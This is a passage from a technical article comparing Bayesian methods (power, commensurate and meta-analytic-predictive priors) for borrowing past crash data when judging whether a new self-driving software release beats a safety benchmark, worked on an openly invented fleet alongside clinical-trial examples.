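(1 − a0) · KL(g ‖ p0) + a0 · KL(g ‖ p1)

Kimura and Bondell (2025), in *Generalized Power Priors for Improved Bayesian Inference with Historical Data*, restate the 2003 theorem that the power-prior posterior achieves this minimum. *Normalized Power Prior Bayesian Analysis* (2022) adds that it is the only distribution that does. Combining the logarithms turns the sum into a single integral of g · ln[g / (p0^(1−a0) · p1^a0)], which is smallest when g is proportional to p0^(1−a0) · p1^a0. Both p0 and p1 contain the initial prior and the new likelihood, so the exponents on each of these add to 1 in the product. The old likelihood appears only in p1, so its exponent is a0.

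In the invented fleet, p0 is Gamma(4.5, 5) and p1 is Gamma(44.5, 55). With a0 = 0.5, the compromise is Gamma(24.5, 30), halfway between them in both parameters.

The theorem supports the form of the discount but can't help anyone choose its size, because every value of a0 is optimal for its own weighting of the two divergences. Kimura and Bondell also question this sense of "optimal", arguing that Kullback-Leibler divergence makes the result sensitive to outliers and to conflict between old and new data. They replace it with a broader family of divergences that has an additional setting, which can make the result more robust. However, the analyst then has to justify a second number, and for most settings the posterior loses the simple form that makes the crash-count calculation easy.

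### Reznik's formula for the best exponent

*The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss* (Reznik, August 2026) gives a formula for the size of the discount. To predict the new data as well as possible, Reznik chooses the a0 that minimizes the expected log-loss. The log-loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave, before the new data arrived, to the outcome that occurred.

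Suppose the model has d unknown parameters and the old data contain N0 observations. Let D be the Kullback-Leibler divergence, per observation, from the distribution that produced the old data to the one that will produce the new. Reznik shows that the part of the expected loss that depends on a0 is approximately

−(d/2) · ln a0 + a0 · (N0·D + d/2)

The first term is the cost of borrowing too little, which leaves the predictions vague. It falls as a0 rises. The second is the cost of borrowing and has two sources. N0·D comes from the real difference between old and new, and d/2 comes from random error in the old data. Setting the derivative to zero gives the optimal exponent:

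a0* = d / (2·N0·D + d)

If old and new are identical, D is zero and the best exponent is 1. Any difference lowers it, and the more old data there are, the lower it goes. Multiplying by N0 gives the best number of effective observations, E*, which obeys

1/E* = 1/N0 + 2D/d

As N0 grows, 1/N0 approaches zero and E* approaches d/(2D), which caps the useful information in the old data. More old data makes the estimate of the old rate more precise, but it doesn't reduce the gap between the old rate and the new one.

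For crash rates there is one unknown parameter, so d = 1, and a million miles can serve as one observation. If the old rate is λ0 and the new rate is λ, the divergence between the two Poisson distributions is

D = λ0 · ln(λ0/λ) + λ − λ0

Measuring exposure in millions of miles doesn't affect a0*, because a smaller unit would increase N0 and reduce D in the same proportion. If the old rate is 0.8 and the new rate is 20% higher, at 0.96, D is about 0.0141. Over 50 million old miles, 2·N0·D is 1.41, and the best exponent is 1/2.41, or about 0.41. The next table applies the formula to other differences between the rates. Its last column uses the new release's 4 crashes in 5 million miles.

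| Assumed new rate | Best a0 | Effective miles | Cap on effective miles | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 (20% lower) | 0.35 | 17.5 million | 27 million | 1.16 |
| 0.80 (the same) | 1 | 50 million | None | 1.02 |
| 0.88 (10% higher) | 0.73 | 36 million | 133 million | 1.06 |
| 0.96 (20% higher) | 0.41 | 21 million | 35 million | 1.13 |
| 1.20 (50% higher) | 0.12 | 5.8 million | 6.6 million | 1.35 |
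| 1.60 (double) | 0.04 | 2.0 million | 2.0 million | 1.52 |

If the new rate were 20% higher than the old one, ten times as many old miles would lower the best exponent to about 0.07 and raise the effective miles only from 21 million to 33 million. If the new rate were 50% higher, even an unlimited old record would count for less than 7 million new miles. A developer with hundreds of millions of old miles therefore has little advantage over one with 50 million if the new software differs that much. With pooling, by contrast, a longer old record always has more influence.

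Reznik checked the formula by exact calculation for data with two possible outcomes. In one case the old success rate was 30% and the new one 50%, with 1,000 old observations and 4,096 new ones. The best exponent was 0.0054, close to the formula's 0.0060, so the old data counted as only five or six observations. Full pooling gave an expected loss of 67 nats, against about 3 for the best discount. Across six cases, the exact optimum differed from the formula's value by 2% to 11%.

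The formula also gives a reason not to use only a rolling window of recent miles. Reznik shows that discounting all the old data predicts better than keeping a random part of it at full weight, even when both leave the same effective size. In the invented fleet, 50 million miles at a0 = 0.2 and a random sample of 10 million at full weight both amount to 10 million effective miles, but the old rate is estimated from 40 crashes in the full data and only about eight in the sample. For one parameter, the gain is at most half a nat. The comparison assumes that all the old miles have the same crash rate. A window of recent miles could still be better if recent releases resemble the new one more closely than older releases do.

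### Using the formula for a safety claim

Reznik's general theorem assumes that the borrowed information, though substantial, is small compared with the new data. This assumption fails just after a release. At the best exponent for a 20% difference, the invented fleet would borrow about 21 million effective miles to supplement 5 million new ones. This may not be a serious problem, because the paper separately analyzes data that fall into a fixed number of categories, and that analysis works at any ratio of borrowed to new data. A mile with or without a crash is close to such a case. But the numerical checks used success rates of 20% to 50%, whereas the invented fleet has less than one crash per million miles. The formula's accuracy has not been tested for a handful of such rare events, so the exponents in the table are best read as approximate.

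Reznik also shows that lowering a0 as new data arrive brings no benefit, at least when the old and new rates are fairly close. The influence of the old data already fades when a0 is fixed. At a0 = 0.2, the 10 million effective old miles make up two thirds of the total after 5 million new miles, half after 10 million and a fifth after 40 million. A developer who also reduced a0 would be discounting the old miles twice. This result applies to the life of a single release and doesn't show that a release from a year ago should get the same exponent as last month's, because the proof compares one constant old rate with one constant new rate. Reznik notes that decaying weights can become useful again when the current rate drifts.

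The larger difficulty is that good prediction and a sound safety claim are different aims. The formula discounts old miles whether the new release is safer or more dangerous than its predecessors. If the release is 20% safer, the best exponent is 0.35, even though counting the old miles in full would tend to make the release look worse than it is. That error is harmless for a safety claim, but making a release look safer than it is could put a dangerous one on the road.

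A pass-or-fail claim also requires a more precise a0 than prediction does. Doubling the best exponent worsens predictions by about 0.15 nats and halving it worsens them by about 0.10, so Reznik concludes that an estimate of D correct to within an order of magnitude is good enough for prediction. Halving the exponent from 0.41 to 0.21 hardly affects the expected quality of the predictions, but it raises the upper bound from 1.13 to 1.25, and the developer can no longer make the claim.

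An analyst also has to supply D, which nobody knows when a release has just gone out. Reznik suggests estimating it from the spread among several old studies, but that estimate could be unreliable. In the invented fleet, the crash counts for the five past releases had a variance of 7.5, slightly less than the 8 that chance alone would produce on average. A simple estimate of the real differences between releases is therefore zero, and the formula would then give full pooling, even though the counts may be trending downward.

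The old rate is fairly well known, so assuming a value for D nearly amounts to assuming the new release's crash rate, which the analysis is supposed to estimate. For a release that is worse than its predecessors, the formula gives an exponent above the tipping point of 0.275 only if the new rate is less than about 28% higher than the old one, or below about 1.02 crashes per million miles. An analyst who uses the formula to justify the claim has therefore already assumed a rate well below the benchmark of 1.2. If the analyst instead assumes a rate equal to the benchmark, the best exponent is 0.12, and the new release can have at most two crashes in its 5 million miles and still pass, the same limit as with no old miles.

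## How does a commensurate prior let two releases have different crash rates?

A power prior treats the old and new releases as having the same crash rate, and accounts for doubt about this by giving the old data less weight. A commensurate prior gives each release its own rate and accounts for the doubt through a possible difference between the two rates. The old miles then count in full as evidence about the old rate, but the larger the difference is likely to be, the less they count as evidence about the new rate.

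Two colorectal cancer trials show why an analyst might want separate rates even when the treatment has not changed. *Combining Nonexchangeable Functional or Survival Data Sources in Oncology* (Murray, Hobbs and Carlin, 2015) explains that a drug combination called IFL did best in a trial published in 2000 and became the standard treatment. A trial published in 2004 then compared the same IFL regimen with two newer combinations. Patients who received IFL in the second trial went slightly longer before their disease progressed, though the difference stayed within the first trial's 95% intervals for nearly all of the follow-up. A model with one curve for both trials can only attribute this difference to chance, while a model with two curves allows for the possibility that it is small but real. There is more reason to expect a difference between software releases, because the software itself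 has changed.

### The model for crash counts

Write λ0 for the old crash rate and λ for the new one. The old crashes follow a Poisson distribution with mean m0·λ0, and the new crashes follow one with mean m·λ. The commensurate prior links the two rates:

log λ | log λ0 ~ Normal(log λ0, s²)

Here log is the natural logarithm, and s is the standard deviation of the gap. Working with logarithms keeps the rates positive and turns the gap into a proportional change. With s = 0.2, the new rate has about a two-thirds probability of being between 18% lower and 22% higher than the old one. In a close medical parallel, *Incorporating efficacy data from initial trials into subsequent evaluations* models hospital admissions for a respiratory virus as Poisson counts, with separate log rates for an earlier vaccine trial and a simulated new one.

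Statisticians usually describe the gap by its precision, 1/s². A high precision keeps the new rate close to the old one, so the analysis borrows heavily from the earlier release's data. When the precision is near zero, the old rate barely constrains the new one.

### Converting s into a discount

For a fixed s, a commensurate prior has nearly the same effect as a power prior with a particular exponent. From y0 old crashes, an analyst can estimate the log of the old rate with a variance of about 1/y0. The new rate differs from the old by a further random amount with variance s², so before the new release has driven at all, the variance for the log of its rate is about 1/y0 + s². A power prior with exponent a behaves like a record of a·y0 crashes, which gives a variance of about 1/(a·y0). Setting the two equal gives

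1/(a·y0) = 1/y0 + s²

a = 1/(1 + y0·s²)

Chen and Ibrahim (2006), in *The Relationship Between the Power Prior and Hierarchical Models*, proved a formal version of this result. In their model, the old and new parameters are independent draws from a normal distribution with variance τ² and an unknown mean. For normally distributed data with known variances and a flat prior on that mean, the model gives exactly the same posterior as a power prior if and only if

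a0 = 1/(1 + 2τ²·n0/σ0²)

where n0 is the number of old observations and σ0² is the variance of each. The difference between two independent draws has variance 2τ², which corresponds to s², and n0/σ0² measures the information in the old data, which for a log crash rate is about y0. Chen and Ibrahim show that the match also holds approximately for generalised linear models, a family that includes Poisson counts, when both data sets are large.

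The table applies the approximation to the invented fleet. It works well even with only four new crashes. Calculating the commensurate posterior numerically instead changes the upper bounds by no more than about 0.02.

| s | Precision | 95% range for the change in crash rate | Equivalent discount | Effective miles | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | −18% to +22% | 0.71 | 36 million | 1.06 |
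| 0.2 | 25 | −32% to +48% | 0.38 | 19 million | 1.14 |
| 0.5 | 4 | −62% to +166% | 0.09 | 4.5 million | 1.40 |

The main practical advantage of s is that engineers can discuss it in terms of crash rates. A safety team can debate whether an update could plausibly raise the crash rate by half, but few people have an intuition for whether an old mile should count as 0.38 of a new one. A judgement about s also stays the same as the old record grows, while the equivalent weight on each old mile falls. Chen and Ibrahim consider this desirable, because a long record should not dominate the result just because it is long.

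The old record's effective crashes, a·y0, can never exceed the precision, 1/s². Reznik's formula for the best exponent also caps the old record's value. Choosing s = 0.2 therefore means that no old record, however long, can count for more than 25 new crashes. The two formulas are nearly the same, because for modest differences Reznik's is close to 1/(1 + y0·d²), where d is the log of the ratio between the new and old rates. With Reznik's formula the analyst has to assume one particular difference, while with a commensurate prior the analyst has to assume only a typical size, with improvement and deterioration equally likely.

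The choice of s still strongly affects the conclusion. The invented developer can make the claim only if s is below about 0.25, a value that allows the new rate to be up to 63% higher than the old one within its 95% range. Even this seemingly cautious prior favours the release. Before the release has driven a mile, the prior gives it only about an 8.5% chance of being worse than the benchmark, because the old rate was so far below 1.2. The release's own record of four crashes then only has to lower that probability to 5%.

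### The spike-and-slab prior

With s fixed, a commensurate prior borrows statically. At s = 0.2, a release with nine crashes would get about the same 19 million effective miles as a release with four. Borrowing becomes dynamic when the analyst gives the precision a prior of its own. A common choice is the spike-and-slab prior, which Murray and colleagues write as a mixture of two parts. With probability w, the precision takes one very large value, so the two rates are practically equal (the spike). Otherwise, the precision lies in a range of small values, so the rates can differ widely (the slab). The spike gains probability if the observed crash rates are similar, and the analysis borrows more. If they differ enough, the slab gains probability and the new release is judged mostly on its own record.

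In a simplified version of the prior for the invented fleet, the spike makes the two rates equal, the slab is the single value s = 1, and each has a prior probability of one half.

| New crashes in 5 million miles | Posterior probability of the spike | Probability the release is worse than the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 68% | 4.7% |
| 9 | 34% | 53% |
| 12 | 6% | 91% |

All three releases would have passed under full pooling. Under the spike-and-slab prior, only the one with four crashes passes, and five would have been too many. The old record still affects the result when a release does badly. With nine crashes, more than twice what the old rate predicts, a third of the probability remains on the spike, and the chance that the release is worse than the benchmark is 53%, compared with 89% on the new miles alone.

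The favourable result with four crashes would not have held if the spike had started with a probability of 40% instead of 50%. The release would then have had about a 6% chance of being worse than the benchmark, too high for the developer to make the claim. Murray and colleagues find that results can be sensitive to w, while modest changes to the other settings usually matter little. They recommend choosing w by working out in advance how the analysis would perform at the expected sample size, over a range of plausible differences between old and new. The influence of w fades as new data arrive, but a handful of crashes provides little information about the gap, which is a problem for any method that estimates the discount from crash counts.

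Medical statisticians developed the commensurate prior to address prior-data conflict. In *Hierarchical Commensurate and Power Prior Models for Adaptive Incorporation of Historical Information* (2011), Hobbs, Carlin and colleagues applied their models to a colon cancer trial, where borrowing made an observed reduction in tumour size statistically significant. The example shows how much the method can change a conclusion, but it is weaker evidence that the new conclusion was correct, because nobody knows the drug's true effect.

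*Commensurate Priors for Incorporating Historical Information in Clinical Trials* (Hobbs, Sargent and Carlin, 2012) extended the method to generalised linear models, so it can be used for crash counts. The paper developed fully Bayesian versions and "empirical" ones, which estimate some of the prior's settings from the data, and used one model to analyse how long colon cancer patients went before their disease progressed. It notes that estimating how much studies vary is notoriously difficult when there are only a few of them. The models still face that difficulty, but they offer a different trade-off between bias, which grows with borrowing when the releases differ, and variance, which borrowing reduces.

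The R package *hdbayes*, by Alt, Chen and Carvalho, fits generalised linear models with commensurate priors, power priors and several alternative priors, so analysts don't have to program the method from scratch.

### Different gaps for different kinds of driving

A power prior normally applies one exponent to a whole data set, whereas a commensurate prior can give each parameter in a model its own precision, so an analyst can borrow heavily for one parameter and lightly for another. Murray and colleagues wanted this for scans that measured blood volume, blood flow and the permeability of blood vessels in 25 cancerous and 27 healthy regions of liver tissue from 16 people. The average curves for volume and flow were similar in the two kinds of tissue, but those for permeability differed substantially, so data from healthy tissue were much more relevant to volume and flow than to permeability.

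Driving software often changes more in some settings than in others. Suppose that 30 of the invented fleet's 40 old crashes happened in 30 million miles on city streets and the other 10 in 20 million miles on freeways, and that the new release changes only how the car merges onto freeways. An analyst might choose s = 0.1 for city streets and s = 0.5 for freeways. The equivalent discounts are 0.77 and 0.29, so the analysis counts 77% of the city evidence and 29% of the freeway evidence. A single discount for both would count too little of the city evidence or too much of the freeway evidence.

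This flexibility leaves each part of the model with less data to estimate its own gap. Murray and colleagues reduce the problem by giving related parameters a common probability of being on the spike, so good agreement in some of them increases borrowing for the rest. This would suit a group of similar city streets better than a mixture of streets and freeways, where a change to merging could affect one but not the other.

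The centre of the gap can also depend on known conditions. The old fleet had 1.0 crash per million miles in cities and 0.5 on freeways, and drove 40% of its miles on freeways. If the new release drives 60% of its miles on freeways, the old rates predict 0.7 crashes per million miles instead of 0.8. An analyst who ignored the new mix of roads would attribute this 12.5% drop to the software, when it came entirely from where the release drove. Including road type in the model corrects for this and leaves s to represent changes in the software. The value of s could also depend on the release. It could be small for a minor repair and larger for a retrained neural network, or it could be based on measured differences in behaviour.

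### Centring the prior on an improvement

Developers usually release software because they believe it is better. Unlike a power prior, a commensurate prior can include this belief by shifting the centre:

log λ | log λ0 ~ Normal(log λ0 + δ, s²)

An expected improvement of 10% corresponds to δ = log 0.9, or about −0.105.

A serious objection, at least in the invented fleet, is that the developer has built the desired conclusion into the prior. With s = 0.3 and no expected improvement, the upper bound is about 1.24 and the developer cannot make the claim. Expecting a 10% improvement lowers the bound to about 1.16, so the release passes with no additional driving. Carlin (2016) warns in *Bayesian Methods in Regulatory Science* that any prior favourable to a company's position risks raising the rate of false positives.

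A defender of the shifted centre could reply that centring the prior on zero is also an assumption. If a developer's last ten releases had each reduced the crash rate, expecting no change from the eleventh would ignore relevant evidence. A negative centre still allows the release to be worse. With δ = −0.105 and s = 0.3, the prior gives a 36% probability that the new rate is higher than the old one, whereas the vehicle-repair model of Fronczyk and colleagues did not allow for any deterioration. A sceptical reviewer could instead centre the prior on a rate 10% higher than the old one, and at s = 0.2 that shift alone would push the upper bound above 1.2. FDA guidance quoted in *From priors to performance* allows a Bayesian analysis to include "initial skepticism" about large treatment effects.

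The reply justifies a centre based on a good record of past predictions, but an engineer's confidence in the latest update is much weaker support. The developer has an interest in the answer, and the school-bus recall shows that an update can introduce a fault its designers did not expect. For a safety claim, it seems sensible to require that the release also pass with δ = 0, and to keep the optimistic centre for planning how many miles a test will need. As another safeguard, Carlin suggests setting a maximum false-positive rate in advance and working backwards to how informative the prior may be.

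Even with δ = 0, an analyst has to decide which old rate to put at the centre. *From priors to performance* describes a version in which all the old data sets share one set of coefficients. This version allows for a gap between old and new releases but makes no use of the differences among the old ones. The five past releases in the invented fleet would share a single rate of 0.8, even though their observed rates fell from 1.2 to 0.5. An analyst who used only the newest of the five, with 5 crashes in 10 million miles, would borrow 8 million effective miles at s = 0.2, and the upper bound would be about 1.05. Using all five would provide 19 million effective miles but a higher upper bound of 1.14.

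## How does a meta-analytic-predictive prior learn from a series of past releases?

The commensurate prior assumes one crash rate for all the old miles, and the analyst has to judge how far a new release's rate might differ from it. A fleet's history provides some evidence of how large that difference might be, because crash rates also differed between past releases. A meta-analytic-predictive (MAP) prior estimates how much the rate varies between releases, as a meta-analysis does for medical studies, and uses the result to predict the next release's rate.

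### The model

Write λ1 to λK for the crash rates of K past releases and λ for the rate of the new one. The model assumes that all of their logarithms come from one normal distribution:

log λ1, …, log λK, log λ ~ Normal(μ, τ²)

Here μ is the typical log rate and τ is the standard deviation between releases. Each release's crash count follows a Poisson distribution, as before. The analyst puts priors on μ and τ and fits the model to the past releases. The model's prediction for log λ becomes the prior for the new release.

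Lesaffre, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *A review of dynamic borrowing methods with applications in pharmaceutical research*, give the prediction for the simple case in which τ is known. If past release k has an estimated log rate θk with variance σk², which for crashes is about 1/yk, the MAP prior is

Normal(Σwk·θk / Σwk, 1/Σwk + τ²), where wk = 1/(σk² + τ²)

The weights limit the influence of any one release. With τ = 0.3, a release with 100 crashes gets only 1.9 times the weight of a release with 10, because even a perfectly measured release is only one example from the range of possible releases.

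The model assumes that releases are exchangeable, meaning that before seeing any crash counts, the analyst has no reason to expect one release to be safer than another, and shuffling their labels would not change the prior. This is weaker than the power prior's assumption that every release has the same crash rate, but it still rules out a steady improvement from one release to the next.

### Five past releases with falling rates

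The invented fleet's five past releases had 12, 9, 8, 6 and 5 crashes in 10 million miles each. To predict the sixth release's rate, the analyst needs a prior for τ. A common choice is the half-normal distribution, the positive half of a bell curve centred on zero. With a scale of 0.5, it puts 95% of its probability on values of τ below about 1. The results here also treat the uncertainty in each log rate as normal, so they are approximate.

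The resulting MAP prior has a median of 0.78 crashes per million miles, close to the overall average of 0.8, although the last two releases had rates of 0.6 and 0.5. Its 95% range is 0.35 to 1.62, and it gives the new release about an 8% chance of being worse than the benchmark of 1.2. After the new release's 4 crashes in 5 million miles, that chance falls to 3.8%. The upper bound on the crash rate is then about 1.16, below the benchmark, so the developer can make the claim. With five crashes, the chance would be 6.5%, which is too high to make the claim.

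If the five counts had come in reverse order, rising from 5 to 12, the MAP prior would have been the same, though few engineers would make the same prediction for a fleet with rising counts as for one with falling counts.

Lesaffre and colleagues note that a MAP prior can include covariates, which weakens the assumption to partial exchangeability: the releases need only be exchangeable after allowing for the covariates. The release number could be one of these:

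log λk = α + β·k + a random deviation with standard deviation τ

When fitted to the five counts with τ set to zero, this line falls by about 20% per release and predicts a rate of 0.40 for the sixth release, with a 95% range of 0.17 to 0.92. For the reversed counts, it predicts a rate of 1.46, which is worse than the benchmark.

The trend makes the safety claim much easier to support in the falling case. The upper bound drops to about 0.9, even though the new release's observed rate is twice the predicted rate. The release would still have passed with six crashes, which is an observed rate equal to the benchmark.

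That result relies on extrapolation. The evidence for any trend is weak, and the data don't show whether an improvement would continue. Extended to the tenth release, the same line predicts 0.17 crashes per million miles. Random error in the slope also affects predictions more the further ahead they are. Even one release ahead, the prediction has an effective sample size of only about 5.5 crashes, compared with 40 if all the releases had the same rate.

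If the prior includes a falling trend, the release should also pass without that trend. The same safeguard applies to a commensurate prior centred on an expected gain. Including a rising trend seems reasonable because it makes the claim harder to establish.

Another response is to drop the oldest data. Lesaffre and colleagues did this with a series of leukaemia trials that ran from 1988 to 2006. To analyse the last trial, they excluded the two earliest, from 1988 to 1993, because antibiotics, transfusion support and other care had since improved, which left two past trials. A developer who dropped old releases, or gave older ones less weight, would similarly have less information about how much releases vary.

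### The cap on borrowing

As with a commensurate prior, the old record can only ever count for so much. Here the limit comes from the variation between releases. If K past releases have driven equal distances and had Y crashes in total, the variance of the predicted log rate is approximately

1/Y + τ²·(1 + 1/K)

The prior's effective number of crashes is the reciprocal of this expression. More miles reduce the first term and more releases reduce 1/K, but τ² always remains, so even an unlimited history is worth at most 1/τ² crashes. With a single past release, the second term is 2τ², the same as in Chen and Ibrahim's formula for the power prior.

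| τ | 95% range around the typical rate | Effective crashes from the five releases | Cap with unlimited history | Safer than 1.2? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −18% to +22% | 27 | 100 | Claim |
| 0.2 | −32% to +48% | 14 | 25 | Claim |
| 0.3 | −44% to +80% | 7.5 | 11 | No claim |
| 0.5 | −62% to +166% | 3.1 | 4 | No claim |

The last column uses the new release's 4 crashes in 5 million miles. With τ = 0.3, the cap of 11 crashes equals about 14 million effective miles at the old rate, which is almost exactly the tipping point. A developer with unlimited miles on an unlimited number of past releases could therefore only just make the claim.

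The cap comes from *Summarizing historical information on controls in clinical trials* (2010), where Neuenschwander and colleagues proposed the MAP prior. They express it as the ratio of the variance within trials to the variance between them. In one of their examples, 930 control patients from 11 fairly similar trials provided as much information as about 90 patients in a new trial. In another, 363 patients from four more varied trials provided as much as about 20.

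A larger set of past data can be less informative than a smaller one if its studies vary more. *Using Historical Control Information for the Design and Analysis of Clinical Trials* (Gsteiger, Neuenschwander and colleagues, 2013) extended the method to counts of brain lesions in multiple sclerosis, a close medical parallel to crash counts. In the general patient population, 1,936 control patients from nine trials provided about as much information as 45 patients in a new trial, while 412 patients from five trials in a more uniform population provided about as much as 63. A developer might likewise learn more from a few closely related releases than from the fleet's whole history.

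### Estimating the spread from a few releases

The weight of the old record therefore depends heavily on τ, and five releases provide little information about it. The five counts are about 74% as probable with τ = 0.3 as with τ = 0, so they hardly favour either value. But the old record carries as much information as 40 crashes if τ is 0, and only 7.5 if τ is 0.3. The counts make very large values of τ unlikely, but within the range that matters most, the prior for τ strongly influences the result.

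| Scale of the half-normal prior for τ | Median τ after the five releases | Effective crashes | Chance the new release is worse than the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.14 | 13 | 2.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 7 | 3.8% |
| 1 | 0.24 | 5 | 4.5% |

The release passes with all three priors, which is mildly reassuring, but the effective number of crashes differs among them by a factor of more than two. With a scale of 1, the 95% interval for τ still runs from about 0.01 to 0.97 after the analyst has seen all five counts.

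Medical analysts have the same problem even with somewhat larger collections of trials. Weber, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Applying Meta-Analytic-Predictive Priors with the R Bayesian evidence synthesis tools*, analysed eight trials and still had a 95% interval for τ of 0.04 to 0.87. They say an appropriate prior for τ is crucial with fewer than five trials. Alt and colleagues advise against a large scale for this prior without many historical data sets, for example ten or more.

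A fleet that changes software every few weeks could soon have more than ten releases, but each would have few crashes. If the same 40 crashes came from 20 releases, each release would average two, and chance would hide most of the real variation between releases. An analyst might learn more about τ from a less serious and more frequent type of crash, but only by assuming that both types vary by a similar amount between releases.

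### The robust MAP prior

A new release may also be unlike any of its predecessors, for example because the developer has replaced a major part of the software. A robust MAP prior allows for this by mixing the MAP prior with a vague one:

(1 − w) · MAP prior + w · vague prior

Weber and colleagues interpret w as the prior probability that the old data are not relevant to the new study. The new crashes then change this probability. Let ZM be the probability that the MAP prior gave to the observed number of crashes, and ZV the probability that the vague prior gave to it. The updated weight on the vague prior is

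w′ = w·ZV / [w·ZV + (1 − w)·ZM]

The analysis borrows more if the MAP prior predicted the count better than the vague prior did, and less if it predicted worse. For the invented fleet, suppose w = 0.1 and the vague prior is Gamma(1, 1.25), equivalent to one crash in 1.25 million miles.

| New crashes in 5 million miles | ZM | ZV | Updated vague weight | Chance worse than benchmark, MAP | Chance worse than benchmark, robust MAP |
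|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16% | 8% | 5% | 3.8% | 4.3% |
| 9 | 2.2% | 2.7% | 12% | 36% | 41% |
| 12 | 0.4% | 1.4% | 26% | 74% | 80% |

The ordinary MAP prior already reacts strongly to bad results. Weber and colleagues explain that MAP priors typically have heavy tails, so they lose influence when the new data conflict with them. The vague component speeds this up only modestly here. For comparison, the new miles alone give 89% and 99% for the two bad results.

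A larger w gives more protection but makes good releases harder to approve. With w = 0.5, the chance that the release is worse than the benchmark would be 59% after nine crashes and 90% after 12. But it would be 7% after four crashes, which is too high for the developer to make the claim. With w = 0.2, the chance after four crashes would be about 5%, which is at the limit.

Making the vague prior extremely vague reduces the protection. Such a prior spreads its probability over implausibly high and low rates, so it gives little probability to any realistic count, and the MAP prior keeps most of the weight. Lesaffre and colleagues warn about this effect, known as Lindley's paradox. If the vague prior in the example were worth a tenth of a crash instead of one, its weight after 12 crashes would be 13% instead of 26%.

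### A clinical example

Novartis used a MAP prior in a trial of secukinumab for ankylosing spondylitis, an inflammatory disease of the spine. The outcome was whether a patient's symptoms had improved by a set amount after six weeks. In eight earlier trials, about 25% of the 513 patients on placebo responded. Weber and colleagues report that the resulting prior for the placebo response rate was Beta(11, 32). A beta distribution describes uncertainty about a proportion, as a gamma distribution does for a crash rate. This prior is equivalent to 11 responses among 43 patients, so each earlier patient counted for about a twelfth of a new one.

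The company could then assign four patients to the drug for every one on placebo. In the final comparison, 15 of 24 patients responded to secukinumab and one of six to placebo, and the trial met its criterion for success. The placebo result was consistent with the earlier trials, but data from only six patients were unlikely to reveal a conflict unless it was large. A new release with few miles would also provide too little data to reliably reveal a smaller conflict with earlier releases.

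That trial used the MAP prior without a vague component, but Weber and colleagues recommend adding one. Assuming a true response rate of 75% in both groups, they found that giving the vague component a weight of 20% in the same design reduced the chance of wrongly declaring the drug effective from 60% to 17%.

### Reporting how much an analysis borrowed

A prior's effective size can be misleading once new data arrive. In the invented fleet, the MAP prior with a scale of 0.5 has an effective size of about 7 crashes, or 9 million miles, based on the variance of the log rate. But after the new release's four crashes, it gives the same upper bound as a power prior with about 17 million effective miles. The MAP prior's long tails inflate its variance, and they become irrelevant when the new data agree with its centre.

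*Posterior Quantification of Borrowing from Multiple Historical Control Data* (Ohigashi, Murasaki and Gosho, 2026) therefore reviews ways to measure borrowing after the new data are in. Its main overall measure is the effective historical sample size, which is the effective sample size of the final result minus the number of new patients. The paper reanalyses the secukinumab trial with eight borrowing methods. All eight gave broadly similar estimates of the drug's effect, but the effective historical sample size ranged from 27 to 269 patients. A safety report that gave only the final crash rate and its upper bound could hide an equally large difference in how much the analysis relied on old releases.

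Ohigashi and colleagues also recommend reporting how much each past study contributed, where the method allows it. MAP priors are weak at this because they merge all the past studies into one prediction before the new data arrive. In the review's second example, patients in an Alzheimer's trial who did not receive the study drug declined by 4.8 points on a cognitive test. The average decline was 4.4 to 6.1 points in three earlier trials, but 8.0 and 8.7 in two others. The MAP prior borrowed the equivalent of only 9 patients out of 709. A method that sorts similar trials into clusters borrowed 259, almost entirely from the three similar trials.

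One or two unusual releases in a fleet's history would raise τ and make every other release less informative about the next one. This is sensible if the next release could be just as unusual, but it wastes evidence if engineers know why those releases differed and have removed the cause. They could then exclude the unusual releases or model the cause with a covariate, provided they decide this before seeing the new release's crashes.

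### Comparison with the other priors, and software

The three methods ask for different judgements:

| Method | What the analyst must choose | What it assumes about past releases |
|---|---|---|
| Power prior | A discount, or one for each release | The same rate as the new release |
| Commensurate prior | The likely gap between old and new, or a prior for it | Usually one shared rate |
| MAP prior | A prior for the spread between releases | Separate but exchangeable rates |
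| Robust MAP prior | The same, plus w and a vague prior | The same, unless the new release is unlike them |

Only MAP priors estimate the likely gap from differences among past releases, so they are worthwhile only when there are several. With just one, they tend to borrow little from it. When Lesaffre and colleagues used a single earlier leukaemia trial, the MAP prior reduced the standard deviation of the estimated treatment effect from 3.29 to 3.10 percentage points, whereas full pooling reduced it to 2.74. For a developer with one long-lived old release, a commensurate prior with a carefully justified gap is simpler and makes the same judgement more explicit.

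Two R packages cover most of what an analyst would need. RBesT, by Weber and colleagues, takes one row of data per study and supports Poisson counts. It fits the MAP prior by simulation, then approximates it with a mixture of gamma distributions, so a developer can state the prior as a short formula before deploying the release. It can also add the vague component, calculate the effective sample size by several methods and include covariates such as the release number. The *hdbayes* package calculates the updated weight directly, without the gamma approximation, and makes it easier to compare power, commensurate and MAP priors on the same crash record.

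## Can the crash counts themselves set the discount?

A MAP prior bases the discount on the differences among past releases. A developer could instead estimate the discount from the new release's own crashes. The standard way to do this is the normalized power prior, which treats a0 as unknown and estimates it along with the crash rate. It works poorly for new releases, because a few crashes contain very little information about a0.

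### The normalized power prior

The analyst gives a0 a prior of its own, π(a0), usually a beta distribution. Beta(1, 1) is uniform, so it treats every discount from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The joint prior for the crash rate and the discount is

π(λ, a0 | D0) = π(a0) · L(λ | D0)^a0 · π0(λ) / C(a0)

C(a0) = ∫ L(λ | D0)^a0 · π0(λ) dλ

C(a0) is the normalizing constant. It makes the power prior for λ integrate to one at every value of a0. For crash counts that prior is Gamma(α, β), with α = 0.5 + a0·y0 and β = a0·m0, and it gives y crashes in m million new miles the probability

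P(y | a0) = Γ(α + y) / (Γ(α) · y!) · (β/(β + m))^α · (m/(β + m))^y

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The posterior for a0 is proportional to π(a0) · P(y | a0), so a discount gains weight if it predicted the new count better than other discounts did.

In the invented fleet, the new release's 4 crashes in 5 million miles had a probability of 18.6% under full pooling (a0 = 1) and 13.9% under a 90% discount (a0 = 0.1), so the new count favours full pooling by only about 4 to 3. The table starts from a uniform prior on a0, with a mean of 0.5.

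| New crashes in 5 million miles | Average a0 afterwards | Chance worse than the benchmark | Same chance, new miles alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.53 | 3.3% | 21% |
| 9 | 0.42 | 29% | 89% |
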